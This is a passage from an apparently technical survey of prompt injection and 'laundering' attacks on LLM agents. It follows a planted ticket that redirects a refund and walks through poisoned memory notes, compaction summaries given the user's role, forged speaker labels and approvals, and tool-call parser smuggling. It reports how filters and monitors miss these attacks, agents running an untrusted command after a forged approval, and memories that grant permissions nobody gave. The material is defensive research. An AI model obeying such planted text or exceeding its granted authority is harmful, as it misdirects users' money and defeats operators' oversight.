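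That loss of utility can be large when the rules are coarse. In PACT's controlled tests, security stayed at 100% at every level of detail, but utility was 8.3% when the monitor treated each call as a single unit. Utility rose to 58.3% with one trust requirement per capability and to 100% with separate roles for each argument. A strict default therefore works best as a temporary state that gives developers a reason to finish the declarations.

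Relaxing the default doesn't necessarily let more harmless requests through. In the endpoint test, IntentFlow's strict version allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. A version that failed open allowed no more of them and let five of 30 attacks through. Completing the registry of endpoints, or asking the user about an unresolved one, addresses the cause more directly.

A strict default should be much less disruptive for routes. The function that runs `issue_refund` can require a one-time approval from the check, valid only for the exact arguments that were checked. A route that a developer forgot to connect to the check would then fail the first time someone tested it, and refunds on the connected routes would go through as before.

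## Laundering through rewriting, memory and trusted tools

A check that covers every argument and every route still fails if a value reaches it with the wrong label. Suppose the agent reads the planted ticket on Monday and saves a note that says "refunds for this customer go to AC-999". On Friday, Dana asks for another refund to the same customer. The agent recalls its note, and AC-999 now looks like something the shop already knew. This is laundering, because nobody endorsed the account. Friday's session doesn't contain the ticket, so a check that looks only at that session can't trace the account back to it.

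### What string matching misses

A system can recover a lost label by searching earlier sources for the value's text. This works as long as the agent copies AC-999 exactly. It fails if the note reads "use the customer's newer account" and the agent later looks up which one is newer, because the call then contains none of the ticket's words, even though the ticket still determines where the money goes.

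In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) use the term "semantic laundering" for rewriting by a model that removes a text's security labels but keeps its meaning. In their example, a log mentions a bug fix in Project Titan, whose name is secret. One model rewrites this as a fix in a "flagship project", and the next rewrites that as "Improved login security". A keyword filter finds nothing in the last version. Wu and Gong therefore attach the label to the record the text came from and pass the label between agents in a signed token.

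Without the tokens, the system's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.53, which shows that the rest of the system depends on them. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught). The 0.95 itself is less impressive, because 160 of the 200 test cases were attacks and blocking everything would have scored 0.89.

Comparing meanings instead of strings catches some paraphrases, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that similarity scores fail on short or restructured outputs. This makes them unreliable for short values such as account numbers. Asking the model where a value came from is no safer because, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), models cannot reliably tell which source in a shared context supplied a piece of content.

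### Why tainting everything is too costly

The cautious alternative is to give each model output the labels of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as the only safe assumption for now. This approach works well for a model with a narrow job. In *SPA*, a quarantined model's output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs and any conditions that decided whether the step would run, so an attacker cannot use that model to turn a ticket's text into a trusted value.

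An agent's main model reads far more, so labels accumulate. They soon block legitimate work, as they did for the basic labelled agent that Costa and colleagues tested. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites the same problem as a reason for better labelling rules. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes simulations of agent systems with different sizes and layouts. Layout strongly affected how far labels spread, but good design alone could not fully prevent the loss of utility. Some labels therefore have to be removed, either through endorsement or through evidence that an input didn't matter.

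*Sightline* takes the second route. In a test with a Qwen3-8B agent, Xu and colleagues removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. A policy like that of FIDES then blocked all 34 attack calls, but 34 is too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

### Twenty-four kinds of flow

Removing labels safely requires knowing what a model did with each input. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, studied this in 4,154 Python files that call language models. They reconstructed the prompts with plausible values, ran them, and obtained 9,083 pairs of an input and an output. Their taxonomy has 24 labels, which describe both the form of the output (prose, structured data or executable code) and how much of the input survives. For the planted ticket, the five levels of survival might look like this:

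| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | AC-999 appears in `account` |
| Meaning | the `note` paraphrases the complaint |
| Main points | the `note` summarizes a long ticket in one line |
| A signal | the model answers yes to "does the ticket ask for a refund?" |
| Nothing | the model ignores the ticket |

These levels indicate how much an attacker can control. Nothing survived in 15.4% of pairs, close to the share in *Sightline*.

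To test the taxonomy, three reviewers judged 353 pairs from files that also contained a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command. They found that an attacker who controlled the input could reach the operation in 110 of them.

| Method | Real flows found, of 110 | False alarms, of 243 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint every output | 110 | 243 | 0.475 |
| Taxonomy only | 108 | 204 | 0.512 |
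| A model reads the code, prompt and output | 88 | 28 | 0.779 |
| Taxonomy, then a model reads the code | 96 | 2 | 0.923 |

The 0.923 is a good result for program analysis, but most of it comes from the second step. The taxonomy alone removed only 39 of the 243 false alarms. The rest depended mainly on checking whether the program passed the model's output to the dangerous operation. In a tool-calling agent, the answer is usually yes, because the model's output is the tool call. An agent would therefore have to rely more on the taxonomy, which has so far been weak on its own.

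An "ignored" label also describes the model's behavior with only one plausible value. A model that ignores an ordinary ticket may still follow a hostile one, so an operator shouldn't permanently drop the ticket's label on that evidence.

### NeuroTaint's reconstruction

NeuroTaint, the auditing tool that Cai and colleagues built, reconstructs flows from an agent's logs. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source's label with it and restores the label when a later session retrieves the entry. For each sensitive call, it then looks for a link to those sources in stages:

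1. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source's text earlier. If the marker appears in the call, the agent copied from that source.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the argument share.
3. It compares their meanings using embeddings, numerical representations of text.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, since one planted sentence can get lost in a long page.
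5. If all of these fail, it asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained neutral text.

The last stage relies on the prediction of a model that also reads the original history, including the attacker's text. The second stage looks too loose for short values because it requires an overlap of only 15% of the shorter text. If the tool compares texts character by character, a single shared character is enough to match AC-310, since it makes up 17% of that value.

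Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.928. Ten of its 13 misses involved content that had changed too much through paraphrase or storage. FIDES scored 0.522, but that comparison means little because Cai and colleagues used it as a detector that treats a path from a source to a sink as evidence of a flow, and flagging every scenario would have scored 0.667. They also applied a much stricter similarity threshold to what they call safe-control policies, which would have reduced the false alarms if those policies cover the harmless scenarios.

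With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. This was partly because stronger agents often refused to act on the planted text, which left no flow to find, but the benchmark still counted one. NeuroTaint also runs after the agent has acted, so it can help the shop investigate a refund to AC-999 but not stop it.

### From a web page to the user's own habit

Agents with long-term memory often have a model condense each session into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a stranger's text look as if it came from the user. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The model stores this as "user workflow memory". In a later task, the agent takes the note for the user's own habit and acts on it.

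They tested this with notes written by several small open models. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a high-risk action that the user had neither requested nor confirmed. With notes from Qwen2.5-14B, 93.3% of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded, and with notes from Llama3-8B all of them did. On 96 cases adapted from AgentDojo, far fewer attacks succeeded, but nearly every note was laundered, in the sense that it presented outside text as the user's history, workflow or approval:

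| Model that wrote the notes | Attack success | Laundered notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.0% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.2% | 96.9% |

The attack rates may be low because the notes often lost details that any action needed, rather than because the agents resisted. With Qwen2.5-14B's notes and no defence, the agent also completed only one of 24 legitimate actions. A better note-taker could keep those details and make the attacks more effective.

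The laundering rates may not apply to current products because the models are old and the prompt for these notes didn't ask them to keep track of sources. Even when notes from Llama3-8B included readable source information, every synthetic attack succeeded if no separate check ran before the tool.

Filters did badly because condensing text into notes removes the suspicious wording. A filter for common injection phrases stopped none of the synthetic attacks on Qwen2.5-14B's notes. Another test used a check that inferred each note's source from its text. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through.

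### The non-amplification rule

The remedy that Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose is a memory firewall, built on the rule that rewriting may preserve information but must not raise its authority. Each claim $q$ in a note gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

Here $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of sources behind the claim. PACT applies a similar minimum when it combines values, and the firewall extends the idea across sessions. Its scale of authority runs

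$$\text{UNKNOWN} < \text{EXTERNAL} < \text{TRUSTEDTOOL} < \text{USERHISTORY} < \text{USER\_CONFIRMED} < \text{SYSTEM}.$$

The rule applies to each claim separately, so one note can contain claims with different levels of authority. Suppose a note records that Dana likes to issue refunds on the same day and that this customer uses AC-999. The first claim keeps Dana's authority, and the second has only the ticket's.

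The software that runs the agent, which the paper calls the platform, records each source when the agent saves a note. The model writes the text but cannot change that record. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code finds the notes that mention the call's account, file or recipient and takes their lowest authority. If the match is unclear, the code uses the lowest authority among all retrieved notes. Reading requires only EXTERNAL authority, but payments, messages and deletions require USER_CONFIRMED. The refund to AC-999 therefore fails, however the note describes the account.

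The minimum is the right rule when a claim needed all of its sources, but it is too strict when one good source would have been enough. If Dana's order record gives AC-310 and a ticket also mentions AC-310, the ticket shouldn't make the account less credible. The firewall resolves such conflicts with a recorded confirmation from the user, so Dana may have to confirm the correct account only because a stranger mentioned it.

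### What the firewall's zero assumes

With the firewall on, no unauthorized high-risk action got through in the main tests. In a set built from recorded AgentDojo runs, it blocked all 629 attacks, which puts the true failure rate on similar cases below about 0.5%. This result depends on four assumptions:

- The platform records every source correctly.
- Every recorded confirmation came from the user.
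- The operator has assigned the right level of risk to each tool.
- The code links each call to the right notes.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that trick the user into confirming a bad action. The legitimate actions in these tests came with confirmations already recorded, so the firewall's perfect score on most of them shows only that it accepts valid confirmations. The tests didn't measure how often it would interrupt Dana or whether she would start approving prompts without reading them.

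When 20% of source records were missing, the firewall still blocked every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions.

### Three ways to launder an origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, covers two further routes besides rewriting. The paper's defence binds a memory's authority to its origin when the agent saves it. It closes each route with a different rule:

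| Channel | How it could affect Dana's refund | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | the agent rewrites the ticket as its own note | the note keeps the lowest trust level among its sources |
| Trusted-tool echo | the agent passes the ticket to the shop's own formatting tool, which returns AC-999 | a tool's output is no more trusted than the inputs to that call |
| Manufactured corroboration | the attacker opens five tickets that all name AC-999 | only independent trusted sources count as confirmation |

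For the last rule, two sources are independent if they have separate identities, different administrators and no shared supplier of data. The shop's customer register and a bank's confirmation service might qualify, but two copies of the register would not. In outline, the check before a consequential call is:

```text
if no untrusted memory supplied the value:            allow
if two independent trusted sources confirm the value: allow
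if the user has just approved this exact call:        allow
otherwise:                                            deny
```

The user's approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once. If the agent changes the account after Dana approves the refund, the approval no longer applies.

Louck tested the design on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1, against simplified versions of other kinds of defence. The table shows how often the attacker's action ran:

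| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links between memories | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking labels within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck's version assumes that all stored memory is clean, so it necessarily performs the same as no defence. That result shows the risk of dropping labels when a session ends, but it doesn't measure either system. In more informative tests with Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it.

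Louck also verified the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a small formal model. No attack succeeded in any of the 3,270 reachable states. Extending the result to any number of memories and sessions relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

Finding two independent sources is difficult in practice. For the new supplier's address, Dana would have to approve the message herself. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often routine actions would have enough confirmation. The check also requires knowing which memory supplied a value. An agent could assemble an account number from fragments in several notes, and Louck leaves tracking such cases to future work.

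### A forged standing approval

An attacker can also write a false record of the user's permission into an agent's memory. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to process two refunds if it had standing authorization and ask for confirmation otherwise. The attacker had written in the agent's memory file that the user had approved such refunds indefinitely.

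AGATE, a check that runs before each tool call, never accepts such text as permission. Approval can come only from the operator's settings or from an event the host software records when a person approves a call. By default, an approval covers the exact arguments, expires after 30 minutes and allows three uses. AGATE blocked the refund in a test where the operator had not listed any tools as generally allowed.

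That setting matters because the agent wouldn't have needed an approval, forged or real, if the operator had declared the refund tool as generally allowed. AGATE would then have relied on its second check, which looks for text from untrusted sources in a call's arguments. The strict setting would also have blocked a legitimate refund until someone approved it, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks agents could complete under that setting.

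Like any string match, the second check can miss rewritten text. In a similar test with a forged approval to delete emails permanently, AGATE blocked one call because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. The check also denied calls in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read.

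AGATE can stop a forged approval earlier by holding changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator reviews them. The hold covers the ordinary tools for writing and editing files, but an agent that can run shell commands may be able to use them to change the same files without review.

### When the label is wrong at entry

If the platform stores the source label for each note, rewriting can't launder the note, because a model can change its words but not its recorded source. However, any mistake in that record carries over to every later step.

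Xu, Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of corrupting the firewall's records. When they forged 10% of confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of risky actions as harmless, 11.2% succeeded. In both tests, therefore, the firewall offered almost no protection where a record was corrupted. Relabelling 10% of outside sources as user history let no attacks through, because high-risk actions need a confirmation regardless of the source.

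Louck's design has no such backstop. Louck argues that requiring two independent sources limits the damage from a compromised one, and tests support this when the compromised source confirms a value from untrusted memory. But if AC-999 enters with a trusted label instead of coming from untrusted memory, the check allows the refund on its first line without looking for a second source.

Both designs label text by the channel it arrives through, so a label can be wrong even without a break-in. If Dana pastes the ticket into the chat, its text is labeled as hers, and Louck's rules give user text full authority to act. Customers may also be able to edit the refund details in their own order records, so the stranger's text could already be in the database before the lookup. The tool-echo rule wouldn't flag it, because the rule tests what the agent passed into the lookup, and Dana's order number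 is trusted.

Besides labelling each field by who can edit it, the shop can have the chat window mark pasted text as external. It should also ask for confirmation before the first payment to any new account, even one with a trusted label. This extra step is reasonable for refunds, but confirming every new recipient would be a nuisance for an agent that writes to new people all day.

Some wrong labels will still get through, so the shop needs a way to undo them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends version history, expiry dates and rollback for agent memory. If each note also lists its sources, the shop can find and remove everything that came from the planted ticket. Without those lists, it would have to search for AC-999 and miss any note that says only "the customer's newer account".

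## Laundering through conversation summaries into the policy

A note in the agent's memory can put AC-999 into a call, but a policy written from Dana's request can still block that call, because the model that writes the policy never reads the note. In a long conversation, however, that model may read a model-written summary that mixes Dana's request with text from tickets, instead of Dana's own words. AC-999 can then get into the policy too, in which case Mellafe Zuvic's circularity objection applies again.

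### Compaction and the request slot

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a summary replaces older turns because the conversation has to fit in the model's context window and responses get worse as it grows. AWS's *Compaction* describes an automatic version for Claude models, which runs when the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The default prompt tells the model to include anything that would help it continue, including next steps, so a good summary would likely keep a detail such as an account number from a ticket.

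Products differ in where they put the summary. AWS's version returns it in a block of type "compaction", and OpenAI's servers return an encrypted item that people can't read. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts the summary as a user message, and so does OpenAI's Codex when it compacts locally. Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and the summary became the latest user message every time. They had set small context limits to trigger compaction often, so these counts don't measure how often users encounter a summary. The compaction code of eight other products also inserts the summary as a user message.

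Progent has a model write a policy from the user's request, which it takes to be the latest user message. Fei and colleagues call that message's position the request slot. After compaction, the slot contains a model's summary of what the user, the tools and any attacker wrote, all under the user's role. Although the summary only quotes the user, the software gives it the user's authority.

Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, and a summary cannot change a policy that already exists. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, so their results are for a modified Progent. Most long-running agents would need the same modification. With a single fixed policy, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 two-task sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

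The experiment tested whether the position matters by varying the content the policy writer received in the slot. The cases came from AgentDojo's banking tasks, and the user's follow-up was a request to continue.

| Text in the request slot | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| User's request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
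| Summary and follow-up | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Follow-up, with the summary elsewhere as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The same summary had no effect on the policy when the software supplied it as a tool result, even though it still contained the attacker's account. That account had become a permission because of where the software had placed the summary.

### The rent case

A user can state the right account and still get a policy that permits the wrong one. In another test by Fei and colleagues, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what is in a notice. The attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account number as plain data. The software then compacts the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

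GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, and two models wrote policies from them. The table shows how often the policies permitted a payment to the attacker's account.

| Content of the notice | Policy from summary, GPT-4o | Policy from summary, GPT-5.5 | Policy from the user's own words, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account as data | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |
| Instruction to pay the account | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

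The summaries recorded the account from the notice alongside the user's, and the policy writer often permitted both. This failure was less common with a stronger policy writer, but it still occurred. When GPT-5.4-mini then acted as the agent, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

### Why summaries flag instructions but not facts

The summarizing models flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in all 159 summaries where the notice contained an instruction, but in only 30 of the 319 where it contained data. A landlord's notice would normally contain an account number, but not an instruction to an AI agent.

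The policy is much less likely to repeat an attacker's details when the summary contains a warning. Fei and colleagues pooled summaries that were written with products' own prompts and had kept the attacker's account, address or link. The policy named it in 7 of the 230 cases with a warning word such as "suspicious" and in 349 of the 536 without one. Adding one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries cut the rate from 61% to 39%, so the warning itself accounts for part of the difference.

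An attacker can avoid being flagged by planting data instead of instructions. This also worked in a live product, Claude Code, whose summaries usually flagged planted instructions. When the notice contained only a field with the attacker's account, every summary that kept the account presented it as the rent account, and the policy permitted payment to it in four of five sessions.

Telling the summarizer to leave out account numbers would prevent the policy from naming the attacker's account, except by a lucky guess. Let the policy have at most $\ell$ characters, and let $2^{-h}$ be the highest probability of any one value for the attacker's identifier, given the text in the slot. If the identifier appears neither in that text nor in the list of tools, the policy names it with probability at most

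$$\ell^2 \, 2^{-h}.$$

For a 1,000-character policy and $h = 40$, that is about one in a million. In the experiments, 918 of 1,472 summaries dropped the identifier, and none of the resulting policies named it.

However, a policy can permit a payment without naming the recipient. Even when the prompt was designed to suppress identifiers, 41% of the banking policies allowed the attacker's transfer, mostly because they allowed transfers to anyone. In a separate test of such policies, the agent reread the poisoned record and paid the account listed there in 26 of 80 episodes.

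### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any summary or detector can separate forged records from real ones by their text. Their theorem covers a text-only pipeline, such as a summarizer followed by a policy writer, whose input doesn't show who wrote which part beyond what the text itself reveals. Call everything the pipeline reads $t$, and pick out one record in it, such as the landlord's notice. Then

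$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

- $P_L$ is the probability distribution of $t$ when a legitimate source wrote the record.
- $P_A$ is the distribution of $t$ when the attacker wrote it.
- $p_L$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities, in those two cases, that the policy permits a sensitive call using the record's account.
- $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which measures how different two distributions are on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

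$$\mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \left|P_L(t) - P_A(t)\right|.$$

The pipeline permits the account with some probability $g(t)$ that depends only on the text. The values $p_L$ and $p_A$ are therefore averages of the same function $g$ under two distributions, so they can't differ by more than the total variation distance between those distributions.

For example, suppose real and forged notices differ only in whether they quote the lease number. Real notices quote it 90% of the time and forged ones 60%, so

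$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.9 - 0.6| + |0.1 - 0.4|\right) = 0.3.$$

A policy that permits the account whenever the lease number appears accepts 90% of real notices and 60% of forged ones, and this gap of 0.3 is the largest the bound allows. Accepting a random tenth of the notices that contain the number would cut the share of forged notices accepted to 6%, but it would also cut the share of real ones to 9%. If the attacker learns to quote the lease number as often as the landlord does, the distance falls to zero, and every text-only pipeline accepts real and forged notices equally often.

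Under this bound, a pipeline can still block forged accounts by refusing genuine ones too. The policies written from the user's own words did this in the rent case: the user had already given an account, so they excluded the one in the notice. A pipeline can also catch planted instructions, which can be easy to distinguish from anything a landlord would write. A list of the landlord's known accounts would make genuine and forged accounts easier to tell apart, and a signature from the landlord's bank would show who wrote the record, so the pipeline would no longer be text-only.

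### The witnessed-request gate

The defence that Fei and colleagues propose gives the agent and the policy writer different texts. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages and the output of any tools the operator has chosen to trust. The design, called a witnessed-request gate, has three steps:

1. **On arrival,** the software attaches a tag, called a witness, to each user message. It computes the tag with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid one for a different message.
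2. **At compaction,** a trusted component copies all the tagged messages word for word and computes another tag over the complete list in order. A model may summarize everything else for the agent.
3. **Before writing a policy,** the gate verifies every tag and the order of the list, and checks that the list includes every message tagged so far. It then passes only those messages to the policy writer.

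The witness for message number $i$ is

$$w_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\mathit{sid}, i, o, x),$$

where MAC is a message authentication code (a standard kind of keyed tag), $K$ is the secret key, $\mathit{sid}$ identifies the session, $o$ is the message's origin and $x$ is its exact text. If any check fails, the gate fails closed, and the agent gets an empty policy that permits no calls.

Each check stops a different attack. Without the witnesses, an attacker could add a forged user message. Without the check on order, an attacker could replace a newer request with a copy of an old one. Without the check that the list is complete, an attacker could drop Dana's cancellation after Dana asks for a refund and then cancels it.

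Fei and colleagues call the resulting property "request integrity", meaning that the policy writer receives either all the authenticated messages, unchanged and in order, or nothing. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but cannot influence the policy written from the request. The proof assumes that the agent cannot access the keys and counters and that no untrusted text, such as a pasted ticket, arrives through the user's channel.

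Carrying text word for word also protects restrictions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which compaction drops a rule the agent had been following. At the shop, compaction might drop Dana's instruction never to refund more than 100 without asking her. Keeping such rules outside the summary added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, though Chen also reports cases where this method fails.

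Signing the summary wouldn't provide request integrity. AWS documents two compaction methods, and the newer one returns a signed summary and rejects it if anyone has altered it. The signature protects the text after the model has written it, but it would be just as valid on a summary that presents the attacker's account as the landlord's.

### Tests of the gate

Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after compaction:

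| Policy written from | Agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Follow-up only | summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

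No attack succeeded through the gate in the 40 episodes where the agent read the summary, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The one attack that succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages had also succeeded without compaction.

In these episodes, moving the summary to a tool result worked as well as the gate. OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar arrangement, with summaries quoted as earlier context, separate from the current request. This isn't enough in the rent case, where a policy written only from the request to pay this month's rent left the recipient unrestricted in every session, because the user had given the account in an earlier message. The gate keeps that message, and it blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

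The researchers also tried eight adaptive attacks on the gate, including replaying, reordering and deleting user messages, each on 76 banking transcripts. In all 608 trials, the policy writer received either the user's exact messages or nothing. This is good evidence that the code implements the proof, but the attacks targeted the records, so they don't show whether the policy writer interprets the user's words correctly.

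OpenAI has already deployed a simpler fix for Guardian, the reviewer that decides whether Codex may take certain actions. Since 15 October 2026, Codex has labelled summaries as the assistant's when it shows them to Guardian. Fei and colleagues edited the summaries in saved sessions so that a payment to the attacker looked like the user's request. Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases before OpenAI's fix and in none of 33 after it.

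They also built their own filter on this principle, which passes on user messages and omits anything marked as a summary. It gave the policy writer the same text as the gate did in all 40 episodes, but it accepted replayed and spliced messages when the records passed through a file the agent could edit. An operator who keeps the user's messages where the agent can't edit them can therefore do without the tags. Otherwise, the tags add little delay, since checking them took less than half a millisecond per request. Nobody has yet tested the gate inside a production agent.

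Other text can reach the request slot without compaction. Memory files and subagent reports can arrive as user messages, and smolagents, another agent framework, gives tool output the user role by default. When Fei and colleagues combined smolagents with Progent, all 16 banking policies named the attacker. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose own memory records permissions that nobody gave, and *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark for stored memories that permit more than their sources did.

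### Values the user leaves to a document

The gate protects values that the user states. But if the user asks the agent to make whatever change the notice describes, the user has named no account to compare with the attacker's. The witnesses don't help, because they mark the same user messages whether the notice is real or forged, and the text-only bound applies again.

A cautious policy writer that refuses to take the account from the notice would also block a genuine change of account. In a version of the rent case, the user asked the agent to pay as the notice requested. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the user's words never permitted the notice's account, while those GPT-5.5 wrote permitted it in 8 of 80 cases where the account appeared as data. GPT-4o's lower rate isn't clearly better here, because the user had asked the agent to follow the notice.

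Dana's request for "the account on file" poses the same problem. Fei and colleagues let the operator authenticate individual fields from trusted tools. The shop could therefore tag the account field in its order record, if strangers can't edit that field, and leave ticket text untagged.

Progent's policy updates can let untrusted data into the policy even without compaction, because they draw on tool results. In the rent sessions, the updates permitted a payment to the account in the notice in 8 of 80 cases before any summary existed. These tests applied updates without asking anyone for approval. The gate controls only the text used to write the first policy for each request, so updates that expand permissions still need approval.

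### Forged speaker labels

The gate keeps the summary out of the policy, but the agent still reads the summary. A false approval there can therefore mislead the agent, which may act on it if nothing separately checks its calls. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) shows that some coding agents make such approvals easy to forge.

Some agents flatten the messages into one string before asking a model for a summary, replacing each message's role field with a text label. If a web page imitates the user's label, the summarizer can't distinguish the text after it from something the user typed, and may record that text as the user's instruction.

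Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in conversations from nine coding agents and ran the agents' real summary prompts on three models, with 15 trials per agent.

| How the agent passes roles to the summarizer | Agents | Summaries recording the approval as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Text labels in one string | pi, opencode, Aider, OpenHands, Cline | 72 of 75 (87–100% per agent) |
| Separate role fields | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 60 |

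In another experiment, which used pi's summary prompt, 87% of the planted approvals became user instructions when they had a forged label, compared with 6% when the same words had no label. A prompt rule against following planted instructions helped much less than removing the label. When Dabirsiaghi applied Gemini CLI's rule to flattened conversations, the rate fell from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model and from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's. A summarizer can follow such a rule and still misattribute the text, because it is meant to record what the user wanted.

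The agent doesn't always act on the false approval. In a live test with pi, the agent refused to run an untrusted setup command before compaction. After compaction, it ran the command in three of six attacked sessions and in none of five sessions without the forged line. In another test, the transcript contained a thorough security review by the agent, and the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs. Most summaries kept the review's warnings alongside the forged approval.

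The best fix is to keep roles in separate fields all the way to the summarizer. Agents that have to flatten the conversation can escape the labels, which means altering any fake label inside a message so that it no longer looks real. Dabirsiaghi also tested a program that compares the summary's claims about the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the laundered approvals and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate claims, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who imitates the user's wording.

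Separate fields do not guarantee that a model will treat their contents differently. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, find that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, even when it is labeled with a different role. Text that sounds enough like a user's might therefore mislead a summarizer that receives the correct roles, despite the 0 of 60 result in Dabirsiaghi's test.

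Typed roles also protect only the summarizer's input. Codex passes these roles to the summarizer correctly and resisted the forged approval, but its local compaction still inserts the finished summary as a user message. In the rent case, the attacker didn't need to forge a label. The summary accurately described the attacker's account as the one in the notice, and the software then gave the whole summary the user's role.

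## When the value checked differs from the value used

Suppose the shop's policy correctly permits one refund on order 5521, to AC-310, based on Dana's own words. The check reads the proposed call, finds AC-310 and approves it. The money can still go to AC-999 if the payment tool uses a different value from the one checked. The check and the tool may parse the same text differently, a normalisation step may treat two accounts as one, or the call or the order record may change after the approval.

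This mismatch can occur without an attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from production sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases.

### Two readings of one call

A model writes a tool call's arguments as JSON. The provider's API, a gateway, the agent framework, the check and the tool may each use a different parser to read them. The JSON standard recommends unique field names but doesn't require them, so if a field is repeated, one parser may keep the first copy and another the last. The check could then approve a refund to AC-310 while the tool pays AC-999. The audit log would show a correct refund because it records the value the check read.

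Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, call this tool-call smuggling. They gave identical inputs to 17 configurations of parsers and validators, including two official MCP SDKs. Of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 read at least one repeated or disguised field name differently. In one test on a benchmark task, the tool cancelled another customer's reservation while the log showed the user's own.

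The 43 pairs show that crafted text can make most parsers disagree. Harmless control inputs produced no disagreement, so the result doesn't show that this often happens by chance. Default values, however, cause trouble in ordinary use. Of 4,693 distinct tool schemas from public MCP servers, 558 (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts, mostly because some components fill in a default for a missing field and others don't. Suppose `issue_refund` had an optional currency field, which the check assumed to be euros and the tool assumed to be pounds. A refund of 190 would pass a limit of 200 euros, but the shop would pay 190 pounds, which is more than 200 euros.

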